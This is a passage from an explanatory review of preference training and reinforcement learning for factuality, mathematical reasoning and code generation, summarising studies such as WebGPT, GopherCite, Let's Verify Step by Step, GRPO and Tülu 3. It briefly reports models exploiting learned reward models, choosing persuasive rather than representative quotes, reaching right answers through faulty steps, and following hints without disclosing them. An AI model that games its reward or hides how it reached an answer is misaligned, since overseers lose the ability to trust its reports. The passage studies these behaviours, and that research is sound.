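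There is good evidence that the wording of some TruthfulQA answers reveals whether they are true. In the original multiple-choice format, a model could look for the odd one out or eliminate paraphrases. TruthfulQA's creators responded in 2025 with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a deliberately simple classifier could still use surface features to tell them apart. The paper keeps 476 pairs on which six such features barely help. On these, the classifier ranks a true answer above a false one 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

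*BenchMarker* (2026) tests whether a model can pick the right answer without seeing the question. This worked for 83% of the questions in a test labelled "TQA", which is almost certainly TruthfulQA, compared with 49% for MMLU. Accuracy was 82.9% on the questions where this worked and 49.9% on the rest. This doesn't prove that the model relied on wording, though. A model could probably guess the question from an option about seven years of bad luck, and reject that option because it knows the superstition.

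Automatic scoring of free-text answers is also inconclusive. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied ordinary DPO to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and scored its TruthfulQA answers with two measures of word overlap. The BLEU score fell from 0.37 to 0.03, while the ROUGE score rose from 0.20 to 0.54. They suspect that the measures disagreed because the model's answers were longer after DPO. A gain on TruthfulQA is much more convincing when people have graded the answers for both truth and informativeness, or when the model also makes fewer errors in long answers.

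### Human preferences for answers with sources

A labeler who reads a confident paragraph on an unfamiliar subject can't easily tell whether it is true. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) made this easier by having the model collect evidence. Its version of GPT-3 could search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages, then write an answer that cited the quotes. Labelers judged whether the sources supported the answer, which is quicker and less subjective than researching the claim themselves.

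The model first learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser as the model. The developers then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and chose the one the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. With citations removed, they preferred its answers to Reddit's top-voted answers 69% of the time.

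Much of this improvement came from best-of-64 sampling. Answers selected this way beat those of the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning with PPO. Combining the two methods helped little more.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system from DeepMind. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google and used the resulting pages to write an answer with one exact quote. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to support it. The reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs. The table gives the share of answers that were both plausible and supported, on 115 factual questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5.

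| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Reference answer and evidence | 83.5% | |

With so few questions, each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so the order of the two best-of-n rows is uncertain. The gain from using the reward model is much larger than this margin. The reward model also helped decide when not to answer. When GopherCite replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5.

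A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative, about the same as the 21.2% for the original Gopher model with a suitable prompt. The share of true answers, whether informative or not, was lower for GopherCite (22.4%) than for Gopher (31.0%), partly because GopherCite almost always gave a definite answer. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Few web pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a model that must quote something has little support for the true answer.

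WebGPT did better, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues attribute this to Bing's filtering and to telling labelers to consider whether a source was trustworthy. GopherCite's developers accepted whatever Google returned. WebGPT still sometimes cited unreliable sources, including one for the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues also warn that their procedure rewards a model for picking quotes that labelers will find convincing, even if the rest of the evidence points the other way. Later experiments with the reading test QuALITY found that people can approve of wrong answers even when the evidence is in front of them.

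### Training on factuality preferences

Automatic fact-checking can replace the human rater. Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one generated biography. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built preference pairs with no human labels at all:

1. A model writes several answers to each prompt, such as ten short biographies of one person.
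2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims, each stating a single fact.
3. A scoring method rates every claim, and the average is the answer's score.
4. Every two answers to the same prompt form a pair, with the higher-scoring one as chosen, and DPO trains on the pairs.

Ten biographies give 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set produced about 13,000 pairs, minus ties.

One scoring method, FactScore, checks each claim against Wikipedia with a small language model. If Wikipedia supports eight of an answer's ten claims, the answer scores 0.8. The other method needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and the model answers it 20 times. If 14 of the answers agree on Paris, the claim scores 0.7.

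This second score measures how confident the model is about the subject, not whether its answers support the claim. If the biography gave Lyon as the birthplace and 14 of the 20 answers were Paris, the claim about Lyon would still score 0.7. The method also depends on the model's confidence matching its accuracy, and preference training can disturb that match.

The table gives the average number of right and wrong facts per answer when Llama 2 7B is asked about people and medical conditions not in the training set. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own version, trained with human preferences.

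| | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO, Wikipedia score | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, confidence score | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training with the Wikipedia score reduced the share of wrong facts in biographies from 30% after SFT to 10.5%. The share of wrong facts was 58% lower than Llama-2-Chat's in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers. Gains were smaller when training started from Llama-2-Chat itself. The average number of errors fell from 6.4 to 4.1 in biographies and from 5.5 to 5.3 in medical answers.

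Using FactScore both to label the training data and to test the result could hide over-optimization. Tian and colleagues therefore had people check answers from Llama 1. The share of facts they judged correct rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers, so the improvement was real. The trained models also wrote more plainly, and GPT-4 rated their tone less conversational than the SFT model's in most comparisons.

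Unlike a biography generator, an assistant has to be helpful as well as accurate. Lin and colleagues studied how these goals conflict, using Llama 2 70B. Their baseline was SFT on human-written answers followed by DPO, with the SFT model judging which answers were more helpful. They then added preference pairs chosen for factuality, but only for prompts that the model classified as needing a factual answer. The full method, FLAME, also replaces the human-written SFT answers to factual prompts with answers from the pretrained model.

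| | Win rate against ordinary DPO | Right facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 27.1% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| SFT, then DPO for helpfulness | 50.0% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| SFT, then DPO for factuality | 40.8% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% |
| SFT, then DPO for both | 51.7% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% |
| FLAME | 51.2% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

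DPO for helpfulness made biographies 22% longer, adding an average of 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 incorrect ones to each. The effect was weaker on a set of factual questions from AlpacaEval, where the share of correct facts rose from 38.6% to 41.6%, although the number of incorrect ones also rose. FLAME had the highest share of correct facts without losing helpfulness, but its biographies still contained slightly more errors than those of the ordinary SFT model.

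Later methods are designed to make the factuality signal more precise. DPO on whole answers also reinforces any false sentences in the chosen answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence separately and ignores the false sentences in chosen answers and the true ones in rejected answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses a yes-or-no factuality label for each answer to correct pairs in which the preferred answer is the less factual one.

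Length can also undermine this kind of training. If a model goes from making ten claims, eight of them correct, to making only three, all correct, its accuracy rises from 80% to 100%, but it tells the reader less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that more factual answers tend to be shorter, so DPO trains models to write much shorter answers. It keeps only the preference pairs that meet a set of conditions, about 3,700 in all. Tian and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both report the number of correct facts, which is a useful check because a percentage alone can't distinguish a better-informed answer from a shorter one.

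### Adding facts or making them easier to reach

In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the average number of correct facts per biography rose from 12.2 to 17.1. The people in the test were not in the preference training data, so the model must have learned the extra facts in pretraining and become better at producing them.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* that reinforcement learning has the same effect on recall. They compared eight pairs of released models, each with an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version. On MedConceptsQA, which asks what medical codes stand for, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%. On PopQA's short factual questions, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 25.2% and the reasoning version scored 38.6%, though the two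 versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 tied at 42.9%.

Medical codes form a hierarchy. A model can work out what code 57.95 means by recalling the chapter on the urinary system, then the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, then the specific procedure. Reasoning models often do this unprompted. Zhang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to work through the hierarchy before answering. This raised its score to 71.7% and cut R1's lead from 23.7 points to 7.5, so V3 evidently had much of the knowledge already.

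Released models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on questions it could not answer, about rare facts it had probably never seen. The reward was based on checking its answers rather than on preferences. They then tested the model on different kinds of facts that are common in web text but that it had failed to recall in three tries.

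| Training on the rare facts | Test facts recalled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| SFT on the right answers | 0.96% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled once | 2.40% |
| The same, with new samples for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO, answers sampled once | 3.37% |
| GRPO, new answers every epoch | 7.69% |
| GRPO, new answers for every update | 10.1% |

Training on fresh samples from the current model accounted for most of the improvement, and making wrong answers less likely added little. The test contained only questions the model had failed, so it could get a few right by luck on a second attempt, but the 0.96% after SFT suggests that this effect is small. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B recalled 7.05% after reinforcement learning and 0.64% after SFT. Reinforcement learning therefore made some facts easier to recall, but the models still failed to recall about nine-tenths of them. How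 often a fact appears in public text is only a rough guide to whether the model saw it in pretraining.

Training a model on a reasoning model's answers may not teach it this skill. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's answers scored 37.5% on MedConceptsQA, compared with 37.9% for the instruction-tuned version and 48.2% for the reasoning version. Zhang and colleagues examined 40 of its wrong answers and found that it often wrote "wait", as R1 does, but then kept its first guess.

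Training after pretraining may still add facts. A chosen answer may contain a fact the model lacks, and DPO makes the sentence stating it more likely. But the model may also learn a more general habit of stating things it doesn't know. Lin and colleagues saw this in a pilot study in which Llama 2 7B wrote some biographies with the help of retrieved documents. In these, 55.4% of the facts were right, compared with 39.1% in the biographies it wrote unaided.

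Training on the better biographies made the model less accurate. SFT on them gave 35.7%, and DPO that preferred them to unaided ones lowered this to 23.5%, with 34.9 errors per biography. When both answers in each pair were the model's own and the one with the higher FactScore was preferred, DPO raised accuracy from 37.9% after SFT to 41.6%. The test covered people who were not in the training data, so it didn't measure whether the model learned the new facts about people in that data. For facts a model lacks, looking them up while writing worked better than any of the training methods in that pilot.

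## Effects on mathematical reasoning

Most problems in GSM8K and MATH have one right answer that a program can check, but preference training on ordinary chat makes little use of this. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report that Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Meta trained partly on human preferences, scores 55.6% on GSM8K without worked examples. They report 56.8% for the pretrained Llama 2 70B with eight worked examples in the prompt. They add that repeated rounds of preference training on general instructions usually improve reasoning test scores moderately and sometimes lower them. When they trained the same chat model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, its GSM8K score rose to 81.6%.

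### Why a good-looking solution can be wrong

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a GPT-4 solution that shows the difficulty. In the problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents.

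GPT-4 correctly counted 5 × 6 = 30 ways for the two moves to turn out. It then reasoned that Bob must return the color he received and counted five favorable ways, one for each color, which gives 1/6. But Bob's bag now holds two balls of the color he received, so there are ten favorable ways and the answer is 1/3. The other steps are sound and clearly explained.

A correct solution could differ from an incorrect one by a single sentence. Someone comparing the two for helpfulness and clarity would have little reason to prefer the correct one, and might choose the incorrect one if its layout were better. DPO is also most prone to likelihood displacement on near-identical pairs, so even a correct label may not help much.

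### Human feedback on single steps

One remedy is to have people label the steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tried this at DeepMind with GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The final dataset had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

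These labels train a process reward model, which predicts after each step whether the solution so far is correct. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right. In the table, the policy generates 96 solutions to each problem, and either a vote or a reward model picks one. The last column gives the share of right answers whose solutions contained at least one wrong step, according to annotators.

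| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Rewarding right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
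| Rewarding high scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Rewarding models for right answers produced almost as many right answers as training them to imitate human solutions, and it needed far less human writing. But it left more errors in the reasoning. For example, one model's solution to a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer, 12.

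The step labels added little. Moving from an outcome to a process reward model cut wrong answers by 0.7 points and faulty reasoning by 0.9, both well within the noise. Annotators checked only 200 solutions per model, and the 3.5% rate of faulty reasoning could be anything from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether one annotator or both had to see an error. A likely reason for the small difference is that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answer, which it was trained to predict, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer.

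Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. Labelers marked each step of GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems as positive (correct and making progress), neutral (correct but making no progress) or negative. They knew the right final answer but saw no reference solution, and they nearly always stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Ivison and colleagues later made their correctness pairs from it.

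Most of these solutions had wrong answers but high scores from the latest process reward model, so each contained a mistake that the model had missed. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

The process reward model estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct, and the product of these estimates determines the solution's rank. A solution with four steps at 0.95 each scores 0.81, while one with steps at 0.99, 0.99, 0.30 and 0.99 scores 0.29 because of its one doubtful step. The product also penalizes length, since eight steps at 0.95 give 0.66. Ranking by the lowest step estimate avoids this penalty and did almost as well, at 77.6% against 78.2% for the product.

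Those percentages are the share of 500 MATH problems solved when the reward model picked one of 1,860 solutions to each problem. Lightman and colleagues report 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model reached 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

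The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. A second experiment did so by training smaller reward models on identical solutions, with the large process reward model replacing the human labelers. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato's team saw no clear benefit because it had too few step labels. Their own results support this explanation, since a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of final-answer labels.

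Step labels therefore improve the choice among solutions, but Lightman and colleagues didn't train GPT-4 on the resulting scores, so their experiments don't show how much a policy would learn from them. The approach is also expensive. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls the need for human labels or known answers the main bottleneck, and replaces both by having a model check each step several times and combining the results. A process reward model is still a learned model and can make mistakes, as the one trained on PRM800K did when it accepted the solution with the colored balls. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a policy can learn to exploit such a model, a risk that automatic checks had removed for final answers.

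### Iterative reasoning preference optimization

Pang and colleagues used only final answers. On GSM8K, their method works as follows:

1. The current model writes 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one.
3. The software pairs right solutions with wrong ones, ten pairs per problem. It adds the dataset's human-written solution to the right ones, so that hard problems have at least one, and skips problems without a wrong solution.
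4. The model trains on these 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, with a copy from the start of the round as the reference model.
5. The new model starts the next round.

The loss on one pair is the DPO loss plus an imitation term:

loss = −log σ(β(Δ_w − Δ_l)) − α · log π(y_w|x) / n_w

Here n_w is the number of tokens in the right solution, β is 0.1 and α is 1. Dividing by n_w makes the imitation term much weaker than the undivided version that Cho and colleagues analyzed. For a 200-token solution, the gradient on the right solution's log-probability has a magnitude of 1/200 = 0.005 from the imitation term and, at the start of training, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 from the DPO term. At a margin of 3, the DPO gradient has also fallen to about 0.005. The imitation term therefore matters most once the margin is large, when DPO alone might continue to lower the probabilities of both solutions.

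| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the right solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 |
| DPO without the imitation term | 61.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the right solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 |
| Full method, round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 |
| Full method, round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 |
| Full method, round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 |
| Full method, round 4 | 81.6 | |

Without the imitation term, DPO did worse than imitating the correct solutions alone, and it brought no gain on MATH. During GSM8K training, plain DPO made the correct solutions less likely, while the full loss made them more likely. An earlier SFT stage didn't fix this. The imitation term mattered less on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where plain DPO raised the score from 77.8 to 82.8 and the first round of the full method raised it to 84.8.

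Training on wrong solutions as well as right ones helped least on MATH. The first round of this training beat SFT on the right solutions by 7.9 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on ARC-Challenge, but by only 0.9 on MATH. Llama-2-70B-Chat solved few MATH problems, and its wrong solutions may have contained so many errors that the model learned little from contrasting them with right ones.

A second round of training with fresh solutions gave 78.0 on GSM8K, while doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8. The gains shrank in later rounds, probably because every round used the same problems. MetaMath reached 82.3 without preference pairs, using SFT on an enlarged set of problems with a model of the same family and size.

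Step-DPO compares individual steps instead of whole solutions. If a solution first goes wrong at step 14, ordinary DPO makes all its steps less likely, including the 13 correct ones. Step-DPO treats those 13 steps as part of the prompt and compares only a right and a wrong version of step 14, as *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) explains. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Step-DPO uses stronger language models to find the wrong step, so its labels are AI feedback even though the subject is mathematics.

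### GRPO and verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also samples solutions and checks the answers, but it trains on the result directly instead of forming pairs. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It drops PPO's value model and compares each answer with others to the same problem:

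advantage of answer i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy answers the pens problem from the first section four times, giving £8, £24, £36 and £9. Only £8 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43 = −0.58.

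| Right answers out of four | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | |

Training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when few other answers to the same problem are correct. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them, so developers prefer large groups and problems of medium difficulty. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per problem.

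Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and PPO's clipped objective is then used to update the policy. The KL penalty goes directly into the loss instead of the reward. The original formula also averages over the tokens in each answer, so it penalizes long wrong answers less per token. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 100 tokens.

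GRPO doesn't require a verifiable reward; *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model to score the answers. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter SFT model's scores from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also raised scores on two Chinese tests by 4.2 and 6.4 points, although the training problems came only from the GSM8K and MATH part of the SFT data.

In RLVR, a program replaces the reward model, so GRPO needs only the policy and the reference model in memory. Like Pang and colleagues' method, this procedure learns from both correct and incorrect samples from the current policy. But Pang and colleagues drew new samples only once per round, while *DeepSeekMath* drew them after every update.

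In 2022, it wasn't obvious that an automatic check would make a better reward than a learned scorer. In Uesato and colleagues' results, training on scores from a learned outcome reward model gave fewer wrong answers than training directly on correctness, and less than half as much faulty reasoning. However, their training ran for only five rounds. Longer training gives the policy more chances to find answers that a learned scorer overrates, but it doesn't make a check of the final number less accurate.

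### Separating the stages

The Allen Institute published Tülu 3's scores after each of its three training stages.

| | GSM8K, 8B model | MATH, 8B model | GSM8K, 70B model | MATH, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 76.2 | 31.5 | 91.1 | 53.7 |
| After DPO | 84.3 | 42.0 | 93.5 | 62.3 |
| After RLVR | 87.6 | 43.7 | 93.5 | 63.0 |

DPO produced most of the improvement, even though its labels were GPT-4o's judgements. This is an exception to the rule that general preferences do little for mathematics. Part of the explanation may be that the DPO data included mathematics prompts, since the developers reused many prompts from SFT. GPT-4o's judgement doesn't seem to have been essential, because Geng and colleagues got nearly the same scores by always preferring the response from the larger of two small models. RLVR was also a short stage that came after DPO had made the easier gains, so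 the scores don't show what it could have done alone. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, made its large gain on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning alone.

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a DPO stage before RLVR helps. They used 70,352 preference pairs and averaged scores over several mathematics tests, including MATH-500 and AIME. Qwen3-4B scored 54.2 after SFT and RLVR, but only 50.5 with DPO added between them. Without RLVR, DPO raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model from 68.9 to 70.3. So DPO can improve a model's scores and still make it a worse starting point for RLVR.

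The paper's own method instead trains the model to read two solutions, write a short analysis and pick the more trustworthy one, imitating the verdicts of a much larger Qwen3 model. The model is then trained on mathematics with SFT and RLVR. After this training, the 4B model scored 55.8. A 14B model scored 69.4, compared with 67.2 without the comparison stage. Training a model to compare solutions may thus prepare it for RLVR better than DPO does, though the gains are small.

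### DPO and GRPO side by side

Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct with DPO and with GRPO. DPO used about 1,200 preference pairs from GSM8K. GRPO used a similar number of GSM8K problems, with four answers per problem and rewards for correct answers and the right format. The table gives accuracy on 200 test questions.

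| Model size | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.5% | 25.0% |
| 3B | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| 7B | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| 14B | 74.0% | 75.5% |

The difference at 14B is only three questions, which could easily be due to chance. The gap at 7B is too large for that, but it is weak evidence about the algorithms because the training seems to have damaged all the models. Mohammadi and colleagues didn't test the models before training, but Qwen's developers had reported GSM8K scores ranging from 73.2% for the 1.5B model to 94.8% for the 14B model. Loading the models at reduced precision, teaching them a new answer format or using the same settings at every size could each have contributed to the damage. The results may mostly reflect how robust each method was to this setup.

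The study also tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning it reflected how the model reached its answer. A language-inference model checked whether the reasoning implied the reference explanation, and a larger language model rated its coherence and correctness. At 14B, GRPO scored 0.491 on the first measure and 0.748 on the second, compared with 0.314 and 0.576 for DPO.

These measures show that GRPO's written solutions were better, but they don't test faithfulness in the strict sense, because a model could guess the answer and then write a flawless justification for it. A stricter test is to put a hint in the prompt and check whether a model that follows it says so. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes followed wrong hints without mentioning them, but they didn't run such a test themselves.

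### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first compared more than 20 released reasoning models. Models trained with reinforcement learning tended to improve outside mathematics too, while those trained with SFT often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Because released models differ in many ways, the researchers also trained two versions of one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One was trained with SFT to imitate correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, and the other with GRPO, with answer correctness as the only reward.

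| | Pretrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

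Both versions learned mathematics about equally well, but only GRPO improved every other score in the table. It raised the programming score by 10.9 points even though the training contained no programming problems. Huan and colleagues also found that GRPO changed the model's token probabilities much less than SFT did, which is consistent with the model keeping more of its other abilities.

Some of these scores reflect answer format more than ability. The baseline is a raw pretrained model, and its score of 10.0 on simple conversational questions suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so the SFT model's 2.3% is far below chance, probably because it rarely answered in the expected form. The programming result is harder to attribute to format, since SFT and GRPO moved the score in opposite directions.

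The experiment didn't test DPO, so it doesn't show whether training on correctness pairs transfers as well as GRPO does. Ivison and colleagues saw small changes in coding and truthfulness after DPO on PRM800K pairs, which suggests a much weaker effect than GRPO's.

### Training in 2026

As of 2026, published recipes for mathematical models rely mainly on SFT, RLVR and on-policy distillation. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of combining them. Some developers run SFT and then RLVR, while more recent pipelines put distillation before RLVR. Others strengthen a teacher model with RLVR before distillation, or train models for separate subjects with reinforcement learning and combine them through distillation.

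In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a solution and a teacher model assigns its own probability to every token. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is log(0.6/0.2) = +1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.30. This provides the detailed feedback that step labels were meant to provide, without human labelling. However, the signal comes from another model, which can be wrong.

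Acikgoz and colleagues tested the order of the stages with Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They averaged scores over six mathematics tests and GPQA.

- A larger teacher wasn't better. The student reached 32.7% with an 8B teacher and 29.3% with a 32B one.
- A student that had already had RLVR started distillation at 38.5% and fell to 28.4%, even as its token probabilities moved closer to the 14B teacher's.
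- Giving the 14B teacher RLVR and the student a short round of SFT raised the final score from 29.2% to 43.8%. That is above the roughly 42% that the teacher scored before its own RLVR.
- When students started RLVR with similar accuracy, those prepared by distillation ended up ahead of those prepared by SFT.

The second result resembles Li and colleagues' finding about DPO, since in both cases the outcome of one training stage depended heavily on the stage next to it. Both studies used fairly small models, and the companies with the strongest mathematical models don't publish enough to show whether they run the stages in the same order.

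Preference pairs have a smaller role in these recipes. OLMo 3 still uses DPO before RLVR, but none of the arrangements Acikgoz and colleagues describe includes a preference stage for mathematics. Step-by-step checking is also changing. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites 2026 research that trains step-checking models without human labels, using formal verification tools that test logical steps by program.

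## Effects on code generation

Tests can check whether a program gives the right output, but not whether other programmers will find it easy to read and maintain. Software engineers call correct behavior a functional requirement, and qualities such as readability, style and security non-functional requirements. Researchers have used preference training to improve both. The clearest gains in correctness come from reinforcement learning on test results, while DPO usually adds little to a model that has already had SFT.

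### Pairs from tests and pairs from taste

The invented pair below is about correctness.

```python
# chosen
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

# rejected
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Both functions are right about 2023 and 2024. Only a test with a year like 1900, which was not a leap year, separates them.

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, built such pairs by having a model write several programs for each instruction and running them. They then paired a random program that passed, as the chosen answer, with a random one that failed, as the rejected answer. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, used problems from APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems with tests, and gave hard tests more weight. A program's score rises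 when it passes high-scoring tests, and a test's score rises when high-scoring programs fail it. After five rounds of updates, the programs with the highest and lowest scores form the pair.

The next pair, also invented, is about readability.

```python
# chosen
def average(prices):
    if not prices:
        return None
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)

# rejected
def average(x):return sum(x)/len(x)if x else None
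```

Both versions return the same result for any list of prices, so testing their output cannot distinguish them. These two studies also automated the labelling of such pairs, which a developer could do by hand. Sivapiran and Uddin used a separate prompt for each quality, such as readability or style. Their security example contrasts a function that hashes passwords with one that writes them to a text file.

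Yin and colleagues counted processor instructions to measure efficiency, independent paths through the code to measure complexity, and tokens to measure conciseness. They used Pylint, a program that flags poor coding practice, to find "code smells", and made insecure programs by inserting vulnerabilities into working ones. No person judged any of these pairs, although the paper's title includes the words "human code preferences". The measures can also conflict. For example, the rejected `average` function is shorter than the chosen one, so it would be preferred for conciseness.

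### How well people judge code

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested 18 software developers on pairs of programs in which one was known to be better. Three developers judged each pair, and a tie counted as half right.

| Question | Pairs | Source of the right answer | Three developers | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which program is correct? | 660 | Tests | 84.9% | 68.9% |
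| Which is faster? | 352 | Count of processor instructions | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Which is more secure? | 207 | Automatic security analyzer | 59.7% | 99.5% |

The low security score comes mostly from ties. The developers rated 73.9% of these pairs as equally secure, and when they chose one as more secure, they were correct about 87% of the time. They evidently missed most of the flaws, yet none reported low confidence in their security judgements.

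Each judgement took 7.8 minutes on average, and each pair took 23.4 minutes of work in total. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost at $6.10 per pair, assuming that developers earn California's minimum wage. At that rate, labeling a dataset the size of UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs, would take nearly 24,000 hours and cost about $370,000.

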